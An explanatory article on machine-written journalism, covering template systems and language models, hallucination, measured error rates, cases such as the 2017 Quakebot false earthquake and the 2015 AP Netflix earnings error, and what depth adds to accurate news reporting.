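# Factual accuracy and depth in machine-written journalism

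## How machines write news

Automated journalism is news text that software produces from data or documents, whether or not a person edits it afterwards. News organisations have used it routinely since the 2010s, at first for company results and sports scores and more recently for almost any subject. They use two kinds of software, template systems and language models. A template system follows fixed rules to insert values from a data table into sentences that a person wrote in advance. A language model, trained on large amounts of text, writes by predicting likely next words. A story's source material is whatever the software works from, such as a spreadsheet, a court ruling or the transcript of a council meeting.

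A machine-written report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the main news. *When Reporters get Hands-on with Robo-writing* (Thurman, Doerr and Kunert, 2017) gives an example from a senior sports journalist at CNN, one of ten journalists in London who tried out news-writing software for the study. In May 2016, there was a riot before Manchester United lost a football match to West Ham. The data feed for a single English Premier League match can hold 2,000 events, from which a program could have written a clear account of the goals, the scorers and the result. But it would have left out the riot, because the feed covers only play on the pitch.

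### Template systems

The software in that research was a typical template system. At workshops in May 2016 each journalist loaded a table of data, built a template on screen and let the program produce the text. The general news reporters worked with Metropolitan Police crime figures for the London boroughs, in a table with 52 variables. Thurman and colleagues give this sentence as a simple case:

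> [Westminster] recorded the highest number of offences for any London borough with [3,899].

The square brackets mark the variables. When new figures arrive, the program replaces the name and the number and keeps the other words, including "highest". The sentence therefore stays true only if the program always fills the first bracket with the borough that has the largest count. The program can't detect a wrong borough, so the person who builds the template has to make sure it selects the right one.

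If the table lacks a figure, the template's author can calculate it from the existing columns. Suppose that Westminster had averaged 3,500 offences a month over the previous eleven months (an invented number). Subtracting 3,500 from 3,899 leaves 399, and dividing 399 by 3,500 gives a rise of 11.4%. The template can then use that percentage in a sentence like any other variable.

The author can also attach any number of synonyms to a word, and the program picks one at random each time it writes. "Recorded" might become "registered" or "logged", so that the reports on thirty boroughs do not all read alike. This is harmless as long as the synonyms have the same meaning, but if the list for "rose" includes "soared", the random choice affects how alarming the report sounds.

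Templates vary their text mainly through branches. A branch is a condition with text attached. If one variable is greater than, less than or equal to another, the program inserts a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph, and otherwise it leaves the text out or uses an alternative. In the Westminster case, one branch could compare the month's count with the average and add "That was 11.4% above its average for the previous eleven months." A second branch inside the first could add a sentence about drug offences only if they had also risen. Branches can be nested to any depth, so a large template can produce reports that look quite different from one another.

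Everything in the finished text therefore comes from a phrase that somebody wrote, a value in the table or a calculation on those values. When a report is wrong, an editor can trace the error to a bad value or a bad rule. But the template's author must decide before the event what might turn out to be news. A template contains only the angles (the points that stories are about) that its author foresaw, and the workshop journalists quickly noticed this limit.

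### Language models

A language model has no stock of ready-made sentences. Developers train it on a very large body of text by having it predict each next word and adjusting its internal numbers whenever the prediction is poor. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Further training teaches it to follow instructions, which is why an editor can ask for 300 words on a planning dispute and get them. To write, the model works out a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and starts again. For a report made of the words w1, w2, w3 and so on, the probability of the whole is

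P(report | source) = P(w1 | source) × P(w2 | source, w1) × P(w3 | source, w1, w2) × …

The source material appears to the right of the bar in every term, and it changes which words are likely, often very strongly. But no step in the procedure compares a finished sentence with the source.

The model's task depends on its input. Given a table, it reads the rows as text and chooses which figures to mention and what to call them. In a template system, the template's author makes these choices. Given a transcript, the model might have to condense two hours of talk into a few paragraphs while attributing each remark to the right speaker. Given a set of documents, it also has to merge accounts that may date from different days or contradict each other.

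Instructions in the prompt narrow the model's task. In *From Perceptions To Evidence*, Ozdemir (2026) had ChatGPT rewrite Turkish news articles in the style of the newspapers that ran them. The prompt required it to preserve every name, number and quotation, and included the rule "Do not add new information, interpretation, or inference." A rule like this makes additions less likely but can't rule them out, because it is only more text on which the model bases its predictions.

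Many tools add a search step called retrieval. The program searches an archive, a news agency's wire or the web for passages that match the request, then has the model write from the best matches, often with links. Tying a model's output to supplied material in this way is called grounding. Grounding lets the model write about events that happened after its training ended, and it gives an editor something to check each sentence against. It does less to ensure that the material is the right material. If the search misses the most important document, or returns an outdated version of it, the model will write just as fluently from what it has.

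Even with good documents, a language model can hallucinate, which means presenting a statement as fact without support in its source material. A model might be asked for a 300-word story from the Westminster figures, which support only a few sentences. The news stories it learned from usually go on to give a cause, some background or a comment from the police, so the model is likely to add these whether or not the source supplies them. It might add that the Houses of Parliament stand in Westminster, which is true. It might equally invent a quotation from a police commander. The table supports neither, so both are hallucinations by this definition, although only the quotation would mislead readers.

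When a source lacks a detail, a model can also fill the gap from old training text. At the end of January 2026, a Turkish newspaper printed a line-up for Fenerbahçe's football match against Aston Villa that included players no longer in the squad. When Ozdemir asked ChatGPT for a Fenerbahçe line-up, it gave almost the same names. A model trained on years of reports about former players would be expected to make this error without a current team sheet, though the similarity does not prove how the newspaper got its list.

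### From earnings reports to general drafting

News organisations first made regular use of automated writing for subjects whose data already came in tables. The Associated Press began to automate its stories on company earnings in 2014, and by the time of the London workshops it was producing up to 3,700 of them a quarter, on American and Canadian firms. It later added minor-league baseball. Also in 2014, a *Los Angeles Times* program called Quakebot published a report on a California earthquake within three minutes of the shaking. In Britain, the agency RADAR, a venture of the Press Association and the start-up Urbs Media, began using the method for local news in 2018. Its journalists write one template for a public dataset and generate a separate version for each area. These early systems all relied on templates. Newsrooms began using language models on a large scale only after the release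 of ChatGPT in November 2022, and since 2023 journalists have used them to draft, summarise, translate and rewrite text on any subject. Reach, one of Britain's largest newspaper groups, launched a tool called Guten in 2024. King's College London's *Local newspapers at risk of becoming zombie titles as local content disappears* describes it as a way to rewrite stories and share them across the group's papers. However, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, most British national news brands do not use AI to write the stories they publish.

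### How much newspaper text is machine-written

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) provide the best available count of AI-written newspaper articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Between June and September 2025, they collected 186,507 articles from the online editions of 1,528 American newspapers and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that looks for the stylistic traces of language models. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and about 4% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others did not. The combined share, 9.1%, is the source of the often-repeated figure of 9%.

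The share varied widely around this average. It was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 8.0% for articles in English and 31.0% for articles in other languages, most of them in Spanish. Two owners of local papers, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. The share was 16.1% for articles on science and technology and 4.3% for those on conflict and war. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used three other detectors on more than 40,000 articles and also found the strongest growth in local and college news, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of using Pangram.

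The 9% figure depends on Pangram, a detector built by two of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, so its accuracy deserves a closer look than usual. False alarms are a small problem. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate across all the news articles studied, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged would be mistakes. A comparison with GPTZero, another commercial detector, gives more reason for caution. GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's for 98.4% of a sample of articles that Pangram had labelled human-written, but for only 78.4% of those it had labelled AI-generated. The team attributes this to differences in how the two programs treat mixed texts. That explanation is plausible, and it means that the boundary between "some AI" and "none" is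 not sharp.

The "mixed" label can cover an article half drafted by a model or one in which a reporter had a few paragraphs polished, so the 5.2% is the better measure of how much news a machine wrote more or less entirely. The 9% probably leaves out some older, template-based automated journalism, because people write the sentences in a template system and a detector that looks for the style of language models may well classify its reports as human-written.

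Articles labelled AI-generated do seem to contain more mistakes. Russell and colleagues manually checked 100 articles with that label and 100 labelled human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Their definition of hallucination is broader than the one above and covers any fluent text that is factually wrong or unfaithful to its source.

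No newer figure replaces the 9%. According to the June 2026 entry in AI News Audit's *Updates*, the team behind that figure has added more recent articles and rescored the whole collection with a later version of Pangram, but the only overall share on the page is still the one for summer 2025. Ozdemir estimates that language models rewrote or revised about 2.5% of the articles at three large Turkish outlets between 2023 and 2026, but this number is hard to tell apart from zero. The classifier got about three articles in a hundred wrong in testing, so it would flag roughly that many even if the newspapers used no AI. Its results also barely changed from year to year, although AI use ought to have grown over that period.

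Estimates for the web as a whole are more recent, and they disagree. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports for the Pew Research Center that one in ten of 10,000 web pages from July 2026 showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at about 24% in August 2026, using a sample of 5.1 million pages dating back to 2019. They say that Pew looked only at English pages and reported the raw output of one detector, whereas they corrected for the errors of two. The restriction to English cannot explain Pew's lower figure, since they found AI text more common in English than in other languages. The difference presumably comes from the error correction or from different standards for how much AI editing counts.

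It is unclear whether the AI share of newspaper articles has changed since 2025. Visokay and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still cite the 9% figure for newspapers. They find that the AI share of the web as a whole has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, which would suggest that the newspaper figure is out of date. But they also mention counts by the company Graphite of newly published English-language articles, which are a closer match to a newspaper's daily output. In those counts, the AI share stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. About 9% remains the best estimate for American newspapers, but it could now be too low.

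## Factual accuracy and how errors enter

A statement in a news report is true if it matches the world. It is faithful if the source material supports it, even if that material is wrong. A report is accurate if all its statements are true and their wording and order do not mislead readers. People use "accurate" loosely for all three because a report with one of these qualities usually has the others, but machine-written news often has only one or two of them.

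If 3,899 is the right count for Westminster in the Metropolitan Police table, a sentence with that number is both true and faithful. If a clerk had typed 8,399 into the table instead, a template would print 8,399, and the sentence would be faithful but false. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the reverse. Language models received false facts to put into sentences, including a date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, with instructions to keep every value exactly as given. Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, so its sentence was true but unfaithful.

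A report can also mislead even when each of its statements is true. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) gives an example from an account of a Memphis Grizzlies win over the Phoenix Suns. The text names a Grizzlies player as his team's leading scorer, then continues "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the Suns.

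Under the strict definition, one wrong figure makes a whole report inaccurate. A looser standard would count only errors that change the story. By that standard, a match report that gives a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34 could still be accurate, because readers still learn who won and why.

A report can be accurate by luck. Thomson and Reiter's *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) describes a program that had no data on future fixtures but wrote that the Suns would next play away to the Boston Celtics. The Suns were due to play Sacramento at home, but if the guess had been right, the sentence would have been true without any support in the data.

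Researchers disagree about whether to measure truth or faithfulness to the source data. Thomson and colleagues chose truth, partly because good reports contain inferences that are very likely but not certain. For instance, a Grizzlies home game almost always takes place in Memphis, but the league stages a few games elsewhere. Measuring truth also lets annotators who know the sport check a claim against any source, without reconstructing what data the program had. The case for measuring faithfulness is that it tests only the software, without blaming it for errors in a police table or crediting it for a lucky guess. An editor needs both measures, because comparing a text with its source can't reveal errors in the source.

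### The earthquake alert of 2017

On 21 June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that had struck near Santa Barbara on 29 June 1925. The US Geological Survey (USGS) keeps such records and emails automatic alerts about new earthquakes. According to the USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, its email software misread the date of the revised entry and sent an alert at 4:49 p.m. with the year 2025. The *Los Angeles Times* program Quakebot turned the alert into an article and a tweet, which appeared at 4:52 p.m., according to the Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday* (2017). The *Times* added a note about the error at 4:55 p.m., according to its update log, which the journalism site iMediaEthics reproduced.

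Quakebot took the magnitude and location straight from the alert, so checking them against it would have revealed no error. The figures described a real earthquake, but one that had happened 92 years earlier. The alert's date, however, was eight years in the future. Few news organisations reacted to the alert for that reason, according to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*. A rule that rejected future dates would have stopped Quakebot too, as would a check of the USGS website, where the earthquake never appeared, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*.

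Accounts differ on whether anyone at the *Times* looked at the article before publication. A *Times* spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post first. The *Anchorage Daily News* wrote that the *Times* had published the story automatically, and the *Times* called the tweet automated when deleting it. Either no editor reviewed the article, or one approved it within three minutes without noticing the year.

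The spokesperson also said that the USGS is the only source for Quakebot posts. The USGS openly trades some reliability for speed. In May 2015, seismic waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan set off alerts for several California earthquakes that never happened. Seismologists quickly deleted the entries, but a software fault kept the cancellations from reaching email subscribers. A program that writes up every alert will repeat such errors.

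### The Netflix share split of 2015

On 15 July 2015, Netflix reported a quarterly profit of $26.3 million, or 6 cents a share. An automated Associated Press story ran under the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts" and gave the forecast as 32 cents. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* explained that Netflix had just split its stock, turning each old share into seven new ones. The 32 cents applied to an old share and the 6 cents to a new one. Dividing 32 by seven gives a forecast of about 4.6 cents for a new share, which Netflix had beaten. Liedtke's *Correction*, the amended version of a story that an AP reporter wrote the same day, used a different survey of analysts and put Netflix two cents above their estimates.

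The automated story contained a second error of the same kind. Business Insider's *Humans* (2015) pointed out that the story said Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when they had more than doubled in value. A 71% fall left the price at 29% of its January level, but an investor who had held one share in January now held seven, worth 7 × 0.29 = 2.03 times as much.

The sentence about the share price almost certainly came from a template, because a later automated Associated Press story, *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts*, contains the same sentence with other numbers. That story credits its data to Zacks Investment Research. The AP had not yet confirmed the cause of the 2015 error when Splinter asked, but the program most likely compared old-share figures with new-share figures. If so, each number it received was correct for one kind of share, and the error arose because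 the meaning of a column had changed overnight, not because the data were false, as the date in the earthquake alert was.

### How small error rates add up

Misdated earthquakes and share splits may be rare in a program's data, but a report contains many statements, and each could be wrong. If each of n statements is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is p^n. For 20 statements at 99%, that is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so almost one report in five would contain an error.

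| Chance that each statement is right | 10 statements | 20 statements | 40 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

The last three columns show the percentage of reports with no errors. For 95% of 20-statement reports to be entirely right, each statement would need to be right about 99.74% of the time. Even if each statement were right 99.9% of the time (an invented rate), about 37 of the AP's 3,700 earnings stories a quarter would contain at least one error if each story had only ten statements.

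Studies usually report the average number of errors per text, m = n(1 − p). When errors are rare and independent, p^n is close to e^(−m). In the example, m is 0.2 and e^(−0.2) is again about 82%.

But errors are seldom independent. One stock split made two comparisons in the Netflix story wrong. When errors cluster, fewer reports contain any error, but the bad ones contain several. In 100 reports of 20 statements each, 20 wrong statements would leave 80 reports free of error if each fell in a different report, about 82 if they fell at random, and 99 if one bad data feed spoiled every statement in a single report. So for a given error rate, the p^n figure is close to the worst case.

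A faulty rule in a template also produces the same mistake in every report that meets its condition, perhaps hundreds in a day. This does more damage than a single error, but the fault is easier to find, and an editor who catches it once can correct the rule and all the affected reports together, whereas independent errors have to be found and corrected one report at a time.

### Kinds of error in writing from data

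Thomson and Reiter sort factual errors into a few types that people without training in linguistics can apply. The examples below come from their text about the Grizzlies and the Suns, which combines output from several programs.

| Type of error | What the text stated | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The Grizzlies led 59–42 at half-time | They trailed 46–52 |
| Wrong name | The game took place on Monday | It took place on Wednesday (days count as names) |
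| Wrong word | Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points | Mike Conley scored 24 |
| Wrong context | Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points | Thomas played for the other team |
| Uncheckable claim | Thomas was averaging 19 points so far that season | The usual sources give no average for that date |

Wrong words can be harder to judge than wrong numbers. The Grizzlies won 102–91. If a report said they won "narrowly", both scores would be right, but most readers would get the wrong idea of the game. A template's author can define "narrowly" as, say, a margin of three points or fewer, but a language model has no fixed cutoff for using the word.

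Some words have exact thresholds. A "double-double" in basketball means ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, such as points and rebounds. The programs that Thomson and Reiter examined almost always used the term incorrectly. A threshold can also make one numerical error worse than another of the same size. If a player had 20 points and nine rebounds, reporting ten rebounds wrongly credits him with a double-double, while reporting eight changes little.

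Annotators need a rule for counting errors because the same mistake can be counted in more than one way. If a report gives Lou Williams 30 points and six rebounds that were really Solomon Hill's, an annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to choose whichever gave fewer errors. These counts do not include missing facts, and they are poorly suited to claims that have lost their attribution or are stated more strongly than in the original source.

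### The basketball reports

Thomson and Reiter tested 21 basketball reports, seven from each of three programs built between 2017 and 2020. The programs were neural networks trained specifically to write such reports from game statistics, and they predate today's general-purpose language models. The reports averaged 289 words. Three paid annotators checked each report. To qualify, they had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a sample text. The researchers kept the errors on which a majority agreed.

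Thomson and Reiter counted 418 errors, about 20 per report. There were 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words and 19 errors of context. Six more were uncheckable claims, three fitted no category, and there was no majority on the type of the remaining 21. Thomson and Reiter thought a usable system would have to make fewer than one error per report, and preferably about 0.1.

Automatic checks had made the reports seem more accurate than they were. The usual check extracted facts from the text and compared them with the data, and some systems scored above 90% on it. When Thomson and Reiter tried an extended version on their annotated reports, it found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it could not detect other types of error. A 2021 contest produced better checks. These could find most wrong names and numbers but were still poor at detecting misleading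 context, according to *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Reiter, 2023), a blog post about the paper of the same name.

Thomson and colleagues later extended the count to 90 machine-written reports, 30 from each program. The programs averaged 24.3, 18.8 and 16.8 errors per report, with the newest making the fewest. Most of the improvement came from number errors, which fell from 10.3 per report to 4.7. Context errors rose from 0.2 to 1.1.

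They also put 40 human-written reports through nearly the same procedure. To keep the annotators alert, they planted 355 false details in the texts, and the final error lists included 94% of them. Apart from these and the uncheckable claims, the annotators found 63 real errors, or 1.58 per report. This surprised the researchers, who had expected very few. Still, the programs made 10 to 15 times as many.

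The human reports contained 3.25 uncheckable claims each on average, compared with about one in the machine-written reports. Thomson and colleagues think this is because the human writers had first-hand information and knowledge of the teams' history. The programs had neither, and their uncheckable claims were almost always false.

### Language models in 2024

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested whether general-purpose language models could write from data without special training. They collected new data between November 2023 and January 2024, so it could not have been in the models' training data. The test set had 100 inputs for each of five tasks: weather forecasts, ice hockey reports, phone descriptions, captions for health charts, and short descriptions of people or things. They gave these inputs to three small open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr,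 and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with instructions to use only facts from the data. Paid annotators and a second model, GPT-4, then marked the errors. An error mostly meant a statement that the data contradicted or did not support, so the test measured faithfulness to the data.

The annotators found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the open models' texts and in 61% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 found errors more often, in 89% to 94% of the open models' texts and 76% of GPT-3.5's. The annotators counted 2.6 to 3.9 errors per text for the open models and 1.4 for GPT-3.5. Kasner and Dušek concluded that the models made too many errors for practical use.

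These errors were concentrated in some texts. Llama 2 averaged 3.18 errors per text. If they had occurred independently, about 96% of its texts (1 − e^(−3.18)) would have contained at least one, but the annotators found errors in 86%. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap, since weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each. The short descriptions, which had the simplest inputs, averaged only 0.11 contradictions per text but 1.01 uncheckable claims. When the models had little to report, they added material that wasn't in the input, and a model might do the same when an editor asks for 300 words on the Westminster figures.

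Several mistakes came from the way the data was laid out. In early trials, a model given a wind speed without a unit would guess one, and could easily confuse metres per second with kilometres per hour. Kasner and Dušek therefore added the units before the final test. The Netflix error also involved units, and labelling the forecast "per old share" might have prevented it.

### What newer models get right

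*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) reports results for newer models on the same test inputs. The table gives the average number of errors per text for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two sizes of the open model Qwen3. The larger Qwen3 had extra training on about 40,000 sets of facts paired with human-written sentences, covering subjects outside the test.

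| Task | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Ice hockey reports | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Chart captions | 0.53 | 1.20 | 0.43 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.76 | 3.37 | 1.86 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 averages about 0.57 errors per text across the five tasks. In 2024, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.4 by the human count and 2.4 by GPT-4's count. Qwen3 8B, which is close in size to the open models of 2024, averages 1.3, about half the error rate of the best of them. The ice hockey reports are the most news-like texts in the test, and the model specially trained for them made about one error in 50 reports. So for a narrow, repetitive job, extra training can matter more than using a stronger general model.

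These comparisons across years are rough because Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to count the errors. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared several earlier models with human annotators at marking errors in text. It found only moderate overall agreement about where the errors were, although the models made mistakes at a similar rate to skilled paid annotators. Song and colleagues also had people check a sample of their texts, and these people ranked the systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.1 did. The improvement is too large to come only from the change in how errors were counted, but small differences in the table mean little.

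The best results on short texts are better still. Kochelka and colleagues asked nine open models to turn one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into one or a few sentences. Another model, Kimi K3, scored the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The two largest models averaged 4.90 and 4.96, and fewer than 1% of their texts contained a hallucination. The six kinds of fault that Kimi K3 recorded, including omissions and use of the wrong language, together affected at most about 4% of their texts. If a long report consisted of ten such passages, each with an independent 4% chance of a fault, about 66% of reports (0.96^10) would have none.

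Better faithfulness does not protect a newsroom against bad data. Kochelka and colleagues made a third of their inputs false and filled another third with invented names. The models were almost as faithful to the false facts as to the true ones, with a difference of 0.05 points on the five-point scale. A modern model that received the 2017 earthquake alert might well have repeated it, as Quakebot did. Llama 4 Scout did openly reject one false fact, an album dated 1848, because the singer had not yet been born. An objection like that would be useful to an editor, but a silent correction like the one to the Battle of White Mountain is riskier, because what the model learned in training could just as easily be out of date.

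Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. The evidence is clearest for contradictions and invented additions, which have become much rarer. It is weaker for wrong emphasis and misleading context, because the people who checked Song and colleagues' texts often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

### Copying figures

Defenders of automated journalism often argue that machines copy figures more accurately than reporters do. This is true of template systems, which don't get tired or lose their place in a table. In the human-written basketball reports that Thomson and colleagues studied, wrong numbers outnumbered all other checkable errors combined. One writer had turned 34 minutes into 43, and others seem to have copied a value from the neighbouring row or column.

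The AP's experience is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Lou Ferrara, then a vice president at the agency, told Splinter that automation had "significantly" reduced errors in earnings stories. He gave no figures, and he was defending the system on the day of the Netflix mistake. But the reporter who covered Netflix that day also got the split wrong. His story originally said it had happened the previous week, and the AP had to issue a correction.

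This advantage applies only to turning the table into sentences, and it disappears if the table is wrong. Journalism.co.uk's *AI-powered journalism*, an article about research by the computer scientist Anya Belz, describes how the Swedish company United Robots received incorrect football scores and its software wrote headlines from them. Unusual events also cause errors because the usual columns no longer mean what the template assumes. In *How automated earnings stories may miss the news*, Roush (2018) reports an industry view that automated earnings stories most often go wrong when they cover mergers or profit figures that depart from standard accounting rules.

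This advantage does not automatically extend to language models and other neural systems. Wrong numbers were the most common error in the basketball programs of 2020. Software from Monok, another Swedish company, summarised existing articles and once changed "7 years-old" to "70 years-old", which an editor caught before publication. Large language models now copy short lists of facts almost perfectly, but a newsroom that only needs to move figures from a reliable table into standard sentences can use a tested template without adding even a 1% risk of error.

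## What depth adds to correct facts

Depth is what a report adds to correct facts to help readers understand an event as well as learn that it happened. It has seven parts: background, comparison, causes, consequences, the people affected, independent sources, and challenges to what officials or companies say.

Suppose a hospital announces that it will close its maternity unit at night from March because fewer women are giving birth there. A report could repeat this announcement correctly and add nothing. For each part of depth, the table gives a sentence that the report could add. The details are invented.

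| Part of depth | A sentence that would supply it |
|---|---|
| Background | Two years ago the hospital promised to keep the unit open day and night. |
| Comparison | None of the county's other four hospitals closes its unit at night. |
| Cause | The hospital has filled only 31 of its 44 posts for midwives. |
| Consequence | The nearest unit open at night is 28 miles away. |
| People affected | One woman due to give birth in March has no car. |
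| Independent source | The midwives' union says its members warned of a shortage last summer. |
| Challenge | The hospital blames a fall in births, but the official register shows a 4% rise. |

The parts overlap, since the sentence that challenges the hospital also compares two years and uses an independent source, the register. "Independent" means only that the source doesn't get its information from the hospital, and the union still has its own interests. The sentence about vacant posts suggests a cause for the closure, but a reporter would still have to find out whether the vacancies led to it.

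Working journalists use sources in much the same ways. In *A Novel Multi-Document Retrieval Benchmark*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the role of each source (a person, document or dataset) in 50,000 news articles about press releases. The main actors in the story made up 19% of the sources, and another 19% gave background. Counterpoints, personal anecdotes, experts and data each accounted for 10% or 11%. More than 30% of the sources neither supported nor opposed anything, so depth involves more than quoting both sides of a dispute.

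A report can be longer without being deeper. For *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025), Chien, Wang and colleagues had language models write up events that the BBC or the Associated Press had covered. In a story about Liverpool signing the Scottish midfielder Kirsty Maclean, the open model Qwen3 added a sentence saying that the transfer came during a "bustling summer transfer window" and mentioning a guide to other clubs' moves. The sentence makes the story longer but explains nothing about the transfer. A match report can add depth in only a dozen words by telling readers that a club has played its last game at its old ground.

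Depth also differs from completeness, the share of the important facts that a report contains. Completeness depends on who decides which facts are important. If they are only the facts in the hospital's announcement, a report could include them all and have no depth. If they also include the vacant posts and the register of births, a report needs some depth to be complete. An article could also investigate the shortage of midwives in depth but be incomplete because it omits when the closures begin.

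### News and truth

In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann drew a similar line between reporting an event and explaining it. He argued that news signals an event, while truth brings hidden facts to light, relates them to one another and gives people a picture of reality on which they can act. Truth in this sense requires much more than factual accuracy. Lippmann thought that news and truth coincide only where social life takes a form that people can recognise and measure. The county clerk's records, for instance, settle whether John Smith has gone bankrupt. But a journalist could explain why he failed "in a hundred different ways", and the records would not show which was right.

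Lippmann also thought that newspapers can usually report only what some institution has already recorded. Bad conditions in a factory seldom became news until the workers went on strike or a health board published a high death rate. Even then, many strike reports barely mentioned what the dispute was about. Telling the truth about steelworkers in Pittsburgh had taken a staff of investigators, a great deal of time and several fat volumes. Lippmann thought no daily paper could normally do that much work, so he did not blame the thin coverage mainly on dishonest editors.

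Automated journalism began with events that stock exchanges, police forces, football leagues and seismologists record in a standard form, where Lippmann's two categories, news and truth, coincide. His argument explains why depth is harder to check than accuracy. An editor can check a profit figure against the company's accounts, but has no such document for the reasons behind a bad year.

Twenty-five years later, the Commission on Freedom of the Press asked more of newspapers. According to Nieman Reports' *1947* (1947), the publisher Henry Luce suggested the inquiry in 1942 and gave it $200,000. Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, chose a dozen scholars to join him on what became known as the Hutchins Commission. In its report, *A Free and Responsible Press*, the commission argued that reporting a fact truthfully was no longer enough and that the press had to report "the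 truth about the fact". It wanted newspapers to report the day's events in a context that gave them meaning. By that standard, a faithful report of the hospital's announcement is unfinished. Lippmann's Pittsburgh example is a fair reply, since no newsroom could provide that context for every story.

The Nation's *Some Reflections on the American Press*, a review of the Commission's report, quotes the demand that newspapers identify "fact as fact and opinion as opinion" and separate them as far as possible, so the Commission was not asking for more opinion. A column can be full of opinions, such as that the night closures are a disgrace, and still have no depth. Pointing out that births have risen challenges the hospital with a fact that anyone can look up.

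### One data feed and angles fixed in advance

The 2016 workshops run by Thurman and colleagues provide the most detailed record of what working journalists thought template systems lacked. The researchers invited 641 journalists in London, of whom 22 were interested, and chose ten with a mix of seniority, technical skill and subjects. Four worked for Thomson Reuters, three for the BBC, and one each for CNN, *The Sun* and the newspaper group Trinity Mirror. Only one had experimented with such software before.

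Each of the four workshops lasted about two and a half hours and had at most three journalists. The journalists built templates from British employment figures, London crime counts or Premier League results, depending on their usual subject. Three researchers watched through a one-way mirror, listened in and followed copies of the journalists' screens. They then interviewed each journalist for 37 to 60 minutes.

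Many of the comments were about two features of the software, one of which was its reliance on a single, isolated stream of data. In the CNN journalist's example, West Ham against Manchester United, the feed would have left out the riot and two other things he considered more important than the play. The match was West Ham's last at Upton Park, its ground for 112 years, and the defeat made Manchester United unlikely to qualify for the Champions League. He thought the data might hold only "10 per cent of the story".

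Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. A program with the league table and the remaining fixtures could calculate Manchester United's chances. A database of clubs could include the date West Ham would leave Upton Park. But no football database records riots, so a program could report this one only after a witness, a reporter or the police had described it.

The other complaint was that authors had to fix the angles in advance. Even with West Ham's leaving date in the data, a report would mention it only if the author had written a branch for a club's last match at a ground, which few would think of doing. A BBC reporter said he couldn't explain or question the numbers, or get a reaction to them, because he had written everything before they came out. The data journalist from Trinity Mirror was more hopeful and thought templates could allow for many outcomes, though building them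 would be "very, very complicated".

A financial journalist at Thomson Reuters described two limits of data feeds in covering the European Central Bank. A feed can show that the bank has left interest rates unchanged, but not how its president answers questions about the decision. It also leaves out what bankers tell reporters off the record, which includes much of what matters. Language models have since solved part of this problem because they can process a transcript of the president's answers, but off-the-record briefings leave no transcript.

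Several journalists also felt that the stories lacked a human angle. The crime reporter from *The Sun* cited the collapse of the retailer BHS, where readers wanted to know how the former owner lived and what had happened to staff and pensioners. A company's accounts may show a gap in its pension fund, but not how that gap affects a particular pensioner.

Ten volunteers who spent an afternoon with one program cannot represent journalists in general, and they may have found its output dull partly because they had so little time to learn it. Their two structural complaints are more reliable because they follow from how template systems work. The journalists also saw a use for the data. A sports editor at Thomson Reuters recalled a feed showing that Leicester City could win a match with only 30% of possession, which gave him a good question that he would have needed a reporter to answer.

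### Angles and sources from language models

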